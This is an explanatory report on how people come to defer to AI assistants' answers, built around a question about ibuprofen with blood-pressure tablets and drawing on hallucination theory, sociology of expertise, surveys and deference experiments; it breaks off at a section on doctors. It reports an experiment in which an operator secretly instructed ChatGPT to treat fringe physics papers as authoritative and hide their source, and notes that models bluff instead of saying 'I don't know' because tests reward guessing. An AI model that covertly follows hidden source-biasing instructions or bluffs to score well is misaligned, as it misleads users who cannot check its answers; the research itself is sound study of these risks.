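# Trust in AI Answers: How Machines Come to Be Treated as Experts and How to Design for Trust That Is Deserved

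## What it means to treat a machine's answer as expert judgement

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in ordinary language, often after searching the web. Each is built on a large language model, software that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. People now ask these programs questions they would once have taken to a doctor or a librarian, and many act on the answers much as they would have acted on a professional's. Researchers study why people do this, when they are right to, and how designers and institutions can bring people's trust into line with how often the answers are correct.

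The rest of this report returns to one example. Someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure has a bad back and asks an AI assistant whether ibuprofen, a painkiller sold in supermarkets, is safe to take with them. Within seconds, the assistant replies in a clear paragraph that a few days of ibuprofen at the ordinary dose is fine for most people whose blood pressure is under control, and that they should take it with food and see a doctor if the pain lasts. It adds links to two health websites. The person takes two ibuprofen tablets without opening either link.

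Whether that answer was good depends on details the assistant never asked about. The NHS, the United Kingdom's public health service, advises people on blood-pressure medicines to tell their doctor before they start ibuprofen, and the danger varies with the medicine. *Comparative effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) on blood pressure* compared ibuprofen and related painkillers with paracetamol in patients with high blood pressure. The upper blood-pressure reading rose by 2 points more on the ibuprofen family overall, but by 6 points more in patients who also took a beta-blocker. For people who combine a diuretic with a drug such as ramipril, the bigger worry is kidney injury. Doctors call this combination plus ibuprofen the "triple whammy", and *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors* cites earlier cases in which patients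 added the painkiller last and developed kidney injury after a median of six and a half days. The same answer could therefore be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another, and neither could tell which from reading it.

### How an assistant produces the answer

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given "ibuprofen can raise your blood", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and "pressure" presumably gets most of the probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Pretraining, the first stage, produces a model that can continue almost any document. In the second stage, post-training, developers reward the model for responses that score well with human or automatic graders, which trains it to answer questions.

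When an assistant searches, the model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the software copies passages from those pages into the text that the model is continuing. The model then writes its paragraph, and in many assistants it also chooses which link goes with which sentence. No separate step checks that the paragraph agrees with the pages unless a developer adds one.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes the move from older search engines to AI assistants as a change from filtering to generation. A search engine ranked existing documents and left people to open several and judge them. An assistant gives them one text in which the searching, selecting and explaining have already been done. Ten search results on ibuprofen might have included the NHS, a manufacturer and a forum post, which visibly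 differed in standing and perhaps disagreed. An assistant's answer puts everything in one voice, so the reader no longer sees those differences.

That voice can be fluent without being right, and the reason is partly mathematical. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur in billions of sentences, so a model learns them almost perfectly. Many facts follow no pattern at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all of them wrong. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for such plausible falsehoods.)

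Kalai and colleagues prove that errors like this would arise even if the training text contained no errors. They turn the model into a judge of statements: if it gives a statement more than a certain probability, count that as a verdict of "valid", otherwise as "error". Then they test the judge on a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors. The model's own rate of error when it writes has a floor:

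error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − (valid statements ÷ erroneous ones) − δ

The fraction compares how many plausible statements of each kind exist. For birthdays it is tiny, since every correct date has 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies, which is usually small after pretraining. So a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones on some subject must write falsehoods if it writes about that subject the way its training text does. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

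Post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance, and does to some extent. But most tests developers use to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student bluffing in an exam, and they extend their analysis to models that search. For the painkiller question, the general warning about ibuprofen and blood pressure appears in so many documents that a current assistant will probably reproduce it. Much less has been written about a particular combination of drugs in someone with a specific kidney problem, but the assistant's answer would read just as smoothly.

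Quattrociocchi and colleagues go much further, arguing that a language model has no internal difference between a true continuation and a false one, since both are draws from the same distribution. They coin the word *Epistemia* for the condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation. Their claim about models looks too strong. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, so that fact settles little, and they cite research in which a model's internal activity carried signals about whether its answer was accurate. Retrieved pages also constrain the output, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues partly grant. Even so, how well an answer reads is poor evidence of whether it is true. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a reply to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, adds that models reproduce the whole outward form of finished reasoning, including the qualifications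 and counterarguments. For example, the advice to "see a doctor if the pain lasts" would read like a clinician's caution even if no step in producing it had weighed this person's risk.

### Words for what the person did

An *epistemic authority* ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge) is a source that is better placed than you to know about some subject, and that you recognise as such. The person with the bad back evidently regards the assistant as better informed about drugs than they are, but that doesn't establish that it is better placed to answer this question about these tablets. When they take the ibuprofen because the assistant said it was fine, they show *deference*, which means believing or acting on an answer because the source gave it. If they had opened the links, followed the reasoning there and made up their own mind, they would have been using the assistant more like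 a librarian, to find sources.

*Expertise* usually means more than a good record of right answers. A training course from Chest Heart & Stroke Scotland, *Heart Education Awareness Resource and Training through eLearning (HEARTe)*, includes a scripted scene in which Evelyn, who takes amlodipine and ramipril, asks at a pharmacy for the strongest ibuprofen in stock. The person at the counter asks what else she is taking and goes to check. The pharmacist then refuses the sale, explains that ibuprofen might raise her blood pressure, and suggests paracetamol. Much of the expertise here lies in asking about other medicines and knowing when to hand the matter to a colleague.

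*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that an assistant cannot have expertise in this sense, because models may reliably pass on what people have already worked out but have no access to the reasons that make it well founded. A printed table of drug interactions is also very reliable without being an expert. PBS quotes Bobby Mukkamala, president of the American Medical Association, making a similar point in practical terms: "It is an assistant but not an expert". Unlike a table, an assistant can ask which tablets someone takes and give a reason when asked for one, though it is disputed whether that amounts to grasping the reason. For the person deciding about ibuprofen, the more pressing matter is *reliability*, meaning how often answers to questions of this kind turn out right.

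*Credibility* is how believable a source seems to its audience, which can be more or less than its reliability warrants. The two links made the paragraph more credible to someone who never opened them, and would have done so even if both pages had advised against ibuprofen. A correct answer full of spelling mistakes would seem less credible than it should.

*Reliance* means acting on a system's output, whatever one feels about the system. *Trust* is reliance that also expects the other party to meet a commitment or a norm, though accounts differ on what this requires. People rely on a bathroom scale and are annoyed if it is wrong. But a pharmacist who carelessly sold Evelyn the ibuprofen would have let her down, because she was counting on the pharmacist to take care. The person with the bad back may trust the assistant in this sense, or may doubt it and take the tablets anyway because it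 is Sunday night and the surgery is closed. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, which makes it hard to study trust by watching what people do, or to predict what they will do by asking about trust.

Following a wrong answer is *over-reliance*, and rejecting a right one is *under-reliance*. If the person takes ramipril and a diuretic, the reassuring paragraph was wrong for them, and they over-relied by following it. If a short course would have been harmless, but they went without it and lay awake in pain because they think nobody should believe a chatbot, they under-relied. *Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. By that definition, someone who follows a correct answer without checking it has relied appropriately, at least in that instance. The definition separates failing to check an answer from being misled by it,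 which writers on the subject often confuse.

### How many people do this, and how far they say they trust it

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* surveyed people in nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Argentina. Simon (2026), a co-author of the report, writes in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. (The comparison over time is based on the six countries with earlier data.) Others see AI answers without looking for them, and 57% of respondents had seen an AI-generated summary in a search engine that week.

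Health questions like the one about ibuprofen are a large part of this. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found that 34% of American adults use chatbots for health purposes, and 22% use them to learn about treatments. Of those who use them for health, 95% find the information at least somewhat helpful. The health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults use AI for health information monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

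People who use AI chatbots report much more trust in them than people who don't. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its yearly Digital News Report, found that 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, including 44% of chatbot users and 17% of non-users. "Users" almost certainly means people who use chatbots for news, because the three percentages are consistent only if users are about a tenth of the sample, and 10% of respondents used chatbots for news each week. On health, KFF (2026) found in an earlier poll that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it to provide reliable health information, against 18% of those who had not. Simon reports that 75% of people who put factual questions to an assistant trust the answers. These surveys cannot show whether people use assistants because they already trust them or come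 to trust them through use, though probably both happen.

The wording of the question also matters. A Gallup poll, which PBS also reported, asked recent users of AI for health information whether they trusted its accuracy. About a third did, 34% did not, and 33% neither trusted nor distrusted it. These results are far from KFF's 69%, and the neutral option may explain much of the gap, since many people seem to have no settled opinion until they are surveyed.

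People use AI answers less hesitantly than their stated trust would suggest. KPMG (2025) found in a global study that 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems, yet in its findings on AI at work, 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% made mistakes in their work because of AI. In KFF's earlier poll, about four in ten of those who had used AI for physical health advice did not go on to see a doctor or other provider. Some had surely only looked up a term, so this is weak evidence that people made decisions without checking the advice. For news, 4% of respondents across 27 markets say they regularly open the sources behind a chatbot's answer, though only 9% use chatbots for news at all.

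The sceptical public and the people acting on answers are largely different people, which explains part of this puzzle but not all of it. Of those Simon describes, 64% gave faster and easier answers as a reason for using AI, while only 21% gave more reliable information. Someone can choose a source for its speed and then act on its answer as though they had chosen it for its accuracy.

People's trust should match reliability, both from one assistant to another and from one answer to the next. Neither trusting assistants less across the board nor building better assistants that earn more trust will achieve this alone. Suppose an assistant answers 100 medicine questions and gets 95 right. A user who follows every answer follows 5 wrong ones. If a stern warning about AI makes the user ignore half the answers at random, they follow 2.5 wrong answers on average, but they also ignore 47.5 right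 ones. The warning reduces over-reliance but creates a great deal of under-reliance. Advertising that restored the user's confidence would reduce the under-reliance but bring back the over-reliance. A useful intervention would make the user more likely to stop at the 5 wrong answers than at the 95 right ones, for example through a question about which tablets they take or a visible sign that this answer is less reliable than the last.

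## Where the authority of experts and machines comes from: sociological accounts

Hardly anyone who takes ibuprofen has read the trials behind the dose on the packet. People accept the dose because they trust a pharmacist or a regulator, or because everyone they know accepts it. Sociologists of knowledge study how such credibility arises. Most of their accounts predate AI assistants, and none fits assistants perfectly.

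### Trust in known persons

Scientists in 17th-century England relied on other people's testimony about nature, even though philosophers such as Francis Bacon and John Locke warned against it. The historian Steven Shapin points out in *Placing the view from nowhere* (1998) that these scientists knew of icebergs and polar bears only from travellers. Few of those who accepted the results of Robert Boyle's air-pump experiments had seen the pump at work. In Shapin's phrase, they held such facts "by courtesy". One way they decided whom to believe was by social standing. Gentlemen credited one another with honour and independence, so a gentleman's standing was reason enough to accept his report.

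Shapin thinks that expertise, and the institutions that produce and vouch for it, now provide much of the credibility that gentlemanly standing once did. Familiarity also helps. In its review of his later collection *Never Pure*, the New York Review of Books describes his view that people accept facts from those they trust in a known role, including plumbers and mechanics as well as physicians.

Many people consult AI assistants even though a program has no honour to lose, which suggests that credibility does not depend on personal standing. Familiarity is a better explanation, since chatbot users trust chatbots more than other people do, though they may have trusted them before they began using them. The maker's name may also add credibility. Someone who would ignore a paragraph on an anonymous website might believe the same paragraph from Google.

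### Numbers and rules in place of persons

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that modern officials and professionals rely heavily on figures because outsiders distrust their judgement. Explicit calculations let a group show that its decisions do not depend on who makes them. Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People* (1997), Christianity Today's review of the book, notes that he rejects the standard explanation, which is that numbers won their prestige through success in the natural sciences.

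The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, justified dams by adding up costs and benefits. The blog Surfing Complexity (2024) stresses in its review that such numbers remained negotiable and shifted with politics. It also contrasts doctors, who had enough power to keep using personal judgement in diagnosis, with regulators, who had enough power to impose objective measures on drugs. The assistant's answer about ibuprofen mixes objective measures with judgement. "The ordinary dose" comes from drug regulation, while "fine for most people whose blood pressure is under control" stands in for a doctor's judgement about a patient, but the assistant states both in the same impersonal voice.

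Porter's account suggests that assistants gain authority from being impersonal, especially among people who suspect that human experts have something to sell or hide. This seems plausible, but a public calculation also constrains the official who uses it, because critics can redo the sums. A user cannot redo an assistant's answer, and the same question may get a different answer tomorrow. The assistant therefore has the same impersonal manner, but not the constraint that justified trusting the calculation. Porter (1996) warns in *Culture of Objectivity* that claims to have escaped the personal may involve "deliberate or unwitting deception".

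Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust* highlights an exception in the final chapter of Porter's book, where he shows that high-energy physicists depend more on detailed knowledge of one another than on formal objectivity. People who can judge each other personally seem to prefer doing so. Impersonal authority appeals most to people who can't, including almost anyone with a medical question late at night.

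### The human face of a system

The sociologist Anthony Giddens (1990), in *The Consequences of Modernity*, uses "expert systems" to mean the bodies of technical and professional knowledge that organise everyday surroundings. (In computer science, the term means a type of program.) Someone who walks upstairs relies on architects and building codes while knowing almost nothing about either. People can trust such a system without knowing anyone who works in it, but they renew or lose that trust at "access points", where they meet its representatives. A flight crew's relaxed manner may reassure a nervous passenger more than accident statistics do, and one bad appointment can make a patient distrust medicine generally.

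The pharmacist who refused to sell Evelyn ibuprofen was an access point. An assistant fills a similar role without a human representative, so on Giddens's account trust should weaken. That does not seem to have happened yet, perhaps because an assistant is as patient and polite as a good representative, at any hour. But it provides less of the substance of a good encounter. When Evelyn asked for ibuprofen, a pharmacist learned that someone on ramipril was about to take the wrong painkiller, whereas the person with the bad back alerted nobody in the health system.

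In *Steven Shapin on the Social Life of Scientific Knowledge*, an interview on The HPS Podcast, Shapin argues that digital communication has made face-to-face contact scarcer and therefore more valuable, even a luxury. If he is right, AI assistants may supplement human experts for people who have easy access to them and replace them for people who don't.

### Sounding like an expert

Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do an activity competently. *Interactional expertise* is mastery of a field's language without the ability to practise it. Collins, a sociologist, acquired the second kind by spending years among physicists who study gravitational waves. He then passed an imitation game, in which judges compare written answers from a real member of a group and from someone posing as one. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins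 and Evans, 2015) describes the test's limits, which were that the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited out giveaways of style. Collins and Evans conjecture that, in a test of language alone, nobody could tell a complete interactional expert from a practitioner.

Outsiders have much cruder ways to judge experts. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on their earlier book, lists three criteria: credentials, track record and experience, of which experience is the best but guarantees nothing. People also use the ordinary social skills that help them choose between politicians or salespeople, such as judging demeanour. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often take fluency for technical expertise because they have few other reliable signs.

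An assistant's expert tone should therefore strongly affect how much people trust it on subjects they don't know well. The assistant has no medical credentials and has never treated anyone, and users know its track record only from answers they managed to check. They are left to judge it by its demeanour, which developers shape in training.

Specialists have better cues than outsiders for judging a paper. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it "professionally done", but they recognised it as fringe work and chose not to study it. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) lists the signs that it was fringe, including an unknown journal, an unknown author, and a small circle of people citing one another. An outsider would have noticed only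 the clear prose and good figures. When an AI assistant draws on such a paper, its answer can omit even the names of the journal and author.

In a demonstration, Collins and colleagues gave a customised version of ChatGPT ten papers from viXra, an online archive that hosts alternative physics. They told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that led back to viXra. Collecting the papers took about ten hours. Two physicists then marked its answers out of ten for correctness. When asked whether optimal packing algorithms could yield the fine-structure constant, a basic number in quantum physics, ordinary ChatGPT scored 7 and 8. The customised version scored 0 from both physicists, though its answer was fluent and detailed. Collins and colleagues see no reason why such answers would not convince non-specialists, but they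 did not test this. The demonstration is therefore stronger evidence of how easily someone can produce a confident wrong answer than of who would believe it.

Assistants may only sound as if they have interactional expertise. Collins thinks that people acquire it by talking with practitioners, and that models, which learn from text, miss what specialists never write down. When Collins and colleagues asked several models to write up a detection involving a neutron star of ten solar masses, only one or two pointed out that no neutron star can be that heavy, and none pointed out that the detector could not have found the system. However, Collins and Evans define this expertise by performance in conversation, so if a model performed well enough, they could exclude it only because of how it learned. Someone asking about ibuprofen has little reason to care how a model learned unless it makes the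 answers worse, and Collins and Thorne place the weakness mainly at the frontier of research rather than in settled knowledge.

American Scientist raises a different objection, that the scheme works best when no one questions which specialty is relevant. Treating a bad back in someone with high blood pressure and weak kidneys involves several specialties, and the hard part may be deciding whose advice should take priority.

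### What people read into a machine

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. If a user typed that they were unhappy, the program might ask how long they had been unhappy. Weizenbaum chose therapy because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without losing credibility. When a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a purpose. ELIZA's users made the same assumption about the program and read understanding into its replies.

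In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalls that his secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that knowing something is a program does not stop people from responding to it as a listener. An "I am an AI" label may therefore do little to reduce an assistant's authority.

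ELIZA explains less about deference, however, because people confided in it but it had no answers for them to follow. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that humanlike qualities make a program seem like something one could defer to, but that people actually defer when they also think it knows better than they do. Most people would not ask just any human being to calculate a dosage, for example.

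Part of that perceived superiority may come from the *machine heuristic*, a term associated with the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar. It is the mental shortcut of assuming that something is accurate and unbiased because a machine produced it. The shortcut works well for calculators. Alone, it would give an assistant more authority for seeming mechanical, but people also hold a negative version, the belief that machines lack intuition and a human touch. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which a conversational style weakened that negative belief, even when the chatbot's health information was badly wrong.

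Lack and colleagues argue that an assistant may therefore get credit for both a machine's objectivity and a person's understanding. Their paper does not test this experimentally, and the claim is complicated by the Gallup poll, in which respondents split evenly between trust and distrust. If the machine heuristic is common, it probably affects how people use an answer in front of them more than what they tell pollsters about AI.

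### Authority through shared use

In 2009 the technology writer Clay Shirky proposed the idea of *algorithmic authority*, people's decision to treat as authoritative an unmanaged process that draws value from untrustworthy sources, without anyone vouching for the result. In *The emergence of algorithmic authority*, he gives Google's search ranking and Wikipedia as examples. The process first combines material from many sources, then people come to trust it because it gives good results. Once each member of a group realises that the others trust it too, looking something up there counts as answering the question.

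Madisonian's *Legal and Algorithmic Authority* quotes Clay Shirky's observation that an authoritative source is one that "you and other members of your reference group trust together". People rely on such sources partly because being wrong on good authority gives them an excuse. Wide adoption should therefore give AI assistants authority even with people who have no view about their accuracy. A summary at the top of a search page would speed this up, because millions of people see it without choosing to consult an AI. Lack and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 1% of people who saw one of Google's AI Overviews clicked through to a source, though some of the others had surely found what they wanted or lost interest.

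Two of Shirky's assumptions fit assistants badly. The first is that users can tell when results are good. In *Frank Pasquale's Assessment of Algorithmic Authority*, Pasquale objected that there is no simple way to check the accuracy of much knowledge, particularly news. Medical advice is easier to check in principle, but a patient may not notice kidney damage for days, and an uneventful week after taking ibuprofen is weak evidence that the advice to take it was sound.

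The other assumption, that nobody manages the process, is wrong because developers train assistants to prefer certain answers. The viXra demonstration shows that an operator can also pick the documents and hide the choice. Users may think they are getting the combined judgement of the internet when the answer comes from ten papers that one person selected.

### Plausibility in place of checking

The newest account describes *Epistemia*, in which plausible language replaces evaluation. Quattrociocchi and colleagues distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to over-trust automated recommendations, and from mistaking a system for an expert. Both of those errors presuppose a source that could in principle deserve trust. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that a language model could not, because it has no beliefs to test or revise. They expect the problem to grow as models improve, and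 to remain even when the answers are accurate. Adding search could worsen it by making answers more persuasive.

The psychology behind this is fairly solid. People treat fluency and confidence as signs of credibility, and in one mock trial that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, jurors rated more confident witnesses as more expert. Shapin's polar bear example poses a problem for the wider claim, because "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment" also describes how Boyle knew about icebergs and how most people know nearly everything. Taking a pharmacist's word skips that labour too, and it is usually sensible to do so.

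It seems to matter most whether someone checked the claims at an earlier stage. A paragraph that closely follows NHS guidance is supported by the work behind that guidance, while one that a model improvises about a rare combination of drugs may have no such support. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do not make this distinction because their concept does not depend on error rates, and this makes it hard to say what evidence would count against it.

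### Whether assistants borrow authority or drain it

Researchers disagree about how trust in AI assistants affects the institutions that people trusted first. One view is that assistants borrow their credibility from those institutions. Collins and Thorne argue that the intelligence in a model's answers belongs to the humans who wrote the material it learned from. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* similarly questions the habit of debating these models as autonomous agents. On this view, the assistant's reply about ibuprofen is believable because generations of doctors and researchers built trust in medicine.

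Collins and Thorne support their claim with a deliberately silly version of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about a game show. ChatGPT failed it in 2023, and models succeeded a year or so later. Collins and Thorne credit the change to new writing about the puzzle or to corrections by hand, but better reasoning would have produced the same result. The claim about borrowed authority doesn't depend on this evidence, because even if a model reasoned superbly about drugs, much of the public's belief in it could still come from the authority of the medical profession.

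On the other view, assistants draw authority away from institutions. Shirky thought algorithmic sources were already weakening institutions' monopoly over certain kinds of authority. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* treats justification as spread across human collectives and examines how relying on models could threaten it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues fear that a single interface will displace peer review and second opinions. The unopened links suggest how institutions might lose authority. If the NHS supplies the content but the assistant gets the credit, the NHS loses one of the contacts that, on Giddens's account, renew people's trust in it.

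Both views could be right, since an assistant could borrow its authority from experts and also weaken theirs. Much may depend on whether readers remember which experts the information came from. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people for years and ask whom they believe when a doctor and an assistant disagree. Even then, they would have trouble isolating the effect of AI, because trust in experts also changes for other reasons. Shapin notes in his interview that science has taken on some of the credibility problems of business and government by joining itself so closely to them.

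### Which cues a designer should distrust

A designer can test any cue by asking whether it would look different if the answer were wrong. Fluent prose, a friendly tone, a company logo and a place at the top of a search page would all look the same. Confident wording and visible "reasoning" seem more informative, but Lack and colleagues point out that the steps an assistant displays may not reflect how it produced the answer.

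Designers do better to connect cues of expertise to evidence than to remove them, because clumsy or timid writing also makes people reject correct answers. An assistant could sound less sure where little research exists. It could also say what kind of source a claim comes from, since an outsider who sees "viXra" doesn't know what a physicist would think of it. Asking about a person's tablets helps only if the reply can change the advice; otherwise it just makes the assistant sound professional.

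Waiting for users to learn from their mistakes probably won't be enough. In a study of eyewitnesses that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, people began to discount misplaced confidence only after they had experience with it. But someone who takes ibuprofen on an assistant's advice may never find out whether the advice was right.

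## What experiments show about how readily people defer

Researchers who study everyday use of AI assistants often can't tell which answers were right. Experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the right answers and can decide when the AI will be wrong. In recent experiments that compared responses to right and wrong answers, members of the public followed the wrong ones only a little less often. Doctors seem to be more selective, but they also ignore a lot of good advice.

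### A chatbot that is wrong on purpose

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone. Others could open a chat window with ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer on about half the problems and the tempting one on the rest, always with a short, confident rationale.

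In the first experiment, people who worked alone got 45.8% of the problems right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct, about 25 points more, and 31.5% right when it was wrong, about 14 points less. They opened the chat on just over half the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The 79.8% figure probably overstates how much the chatbot changed people's minds. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people working alone were wrong on 54% of the problems, presumably often in the same way. Someone who had already thought of "10 cents" before reading it in the chat was agreeing more than deferring. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, though it includes people who ignored the chat. In the second experiment, participants with no time limit got 46.9% right on a problem without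 the chatbot. Those who opened the chat at least twice got only 20.4% right when it was wrong, though part of that gap may reflect who chose to open it.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Confidence did not fall reliably among people who happened to get more wrong answers from it. People who said they trusted AI followed more of the wrong answers, and people who did better on a short intelligence test followed fewer.

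Time pressure made little difference to how often people deferred to the chatbot. In the second experiment, half the participants had 30 seconds for each problem. They followed 72.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 74.6% for people who had no time limit. The limit did reduce accuracy without the chatbot, from 46.9% to 32.6%, whereas frequent users still got 71.3% right under time pressure when the chatbot was correct. People in a hurry can therefore gain a lot from an accurate assistant, but they have little time to notice its mistakes.

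In the third experiment, half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among the other participants. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Even so, they got only 45.5% of problems right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they worked without it.

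Shaw and Nave tested the money and the feedback together, so their results can't show which one helped. The feedback could not have told people whether the chatbot would be right about the next problem, because that was random. People must have checked more of its answers, which is easy with this kind of problem. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, not $1.10. Someone asking about ibuprofen can't check the answer with simple arithmetic.

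Shaw and Nave call what they observed *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which people deliberately hand part of a task to a tool but keep thinking. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they counted 73.2% of cases as surrender. However, they infer surrender from the person's final answer, so someone who worked through the chatbot's rationale and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the rationale. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people follow wrong answers, but weaker evidence of how little they think first.

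### Giving up "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured whether AI makes people less likely to hold back when they are unsure, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. A person who is unsure about a painkiller, for example, can hold back by not taking it until they have asked a pharmacist. The paper reports five experiments with 3,132 people.

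Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat that used stored wrong answers, the rate fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it, the largest drop in the series.

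People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the three later experiments, in the conditions without money at stake, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. If people had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, the share of correct answers would have stayed the same. Some people must therefore have accepted the AI's wrong answer to questions they would otherwise have got right, by knowing the answer or guessing it.

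One of the experiments also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, people's average confidence was about 30, and they got 28% right, so they seem to have had a fair idea of how little they knew. With AI, their confidence was about 76 and they got 10% right.

Money made people a little more willing to decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and did neither if they declined. When a reminder of this appeared with every question, people without AI declined 41% of the time instead of 32%, and people with AI declined 8% instead of 2%. Those with AI also asked it for help less often and got 16% right instead of 11%. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically,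 like a summary at the top of a search page. Among people with no money at stake, declining fell from 35% to 1%.

These people may not have made a mistake, given what they knew. Suppose someone expected the AI to be right 80% of the time. Following it would earn them 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 cents per question on average, while declining would earn nothing. Declining is the better choice only if they think the answer is more likely to be wrong than right. Participants presumably did not know that the researchers had picked the questions to defeat the AI, and stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest one right. The results are still worrying, because people whose own knowledge was poor became very confident after reading a single unsupported sentence.

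### Friendly wording and visible reasoning

The wording of an answer also affects how much people believe it. In an experiment by Liao and Sundar that McVerry reports, 477 people thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a list, and the chatbot replied with false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found a highly conversational chatbot more credible than a less conversational one, even when the claim was absurd.

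Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people more doubtful. A small warning icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the information, as nearly half of those who had the option did. People who chose to check may have been more doubtful to begin with. Because every answer was false, the experiment also could not show whether checking helped people tell true answers from false ones or just made them warier in general.

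Many assistants now also display text that looks like the steps they took to reach an answer. Developers call this text a *chain of thought* and sometimes show users only a summary of it. Lack and colleagues argue that it makes a program seem to think and understand. They review other people's studies, present no new data, and say that such text does not necessarily increase deference. They still recommend discouraging people from asking models for their reasons, which seems premature because the experimental evidence is mixed.

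*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how explanations affect people's trust in AI answers. In the study, 125 high-school graduates each judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. People who saw only the answers accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the full reasoning text accepted 75% and 54%. Those who saw a one-sided explanation, which a second model wrote afterwards to defend the answer, accepted 74% and 58%. Those who saw arguments both for and against the answer accepted 68% and 47%.

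Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their results fit this for one-sided explanations but not for reasoning text, which led people to accept more right answers and no more wrong ones. Overall accuracy with reasoning text was 60.4%, the same as with arguments for and against the answer. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that nothing helped much, since guessing at random would have produced 50% accuracy.

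People may also judge the reasoning by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave users chains of reasoning with deliberate flaws and found that their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. They often did not notice when the reasoning skipped a step. Someone who hopes that ibuprofen is safe, for example, would probably consider the reasoning thorough if it concluded that the drug is safe.

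### Doctors and AI advice

Professionals have knowledge that should help them to catch an AI's mistakes. It does help, but it doesn't make them immune.

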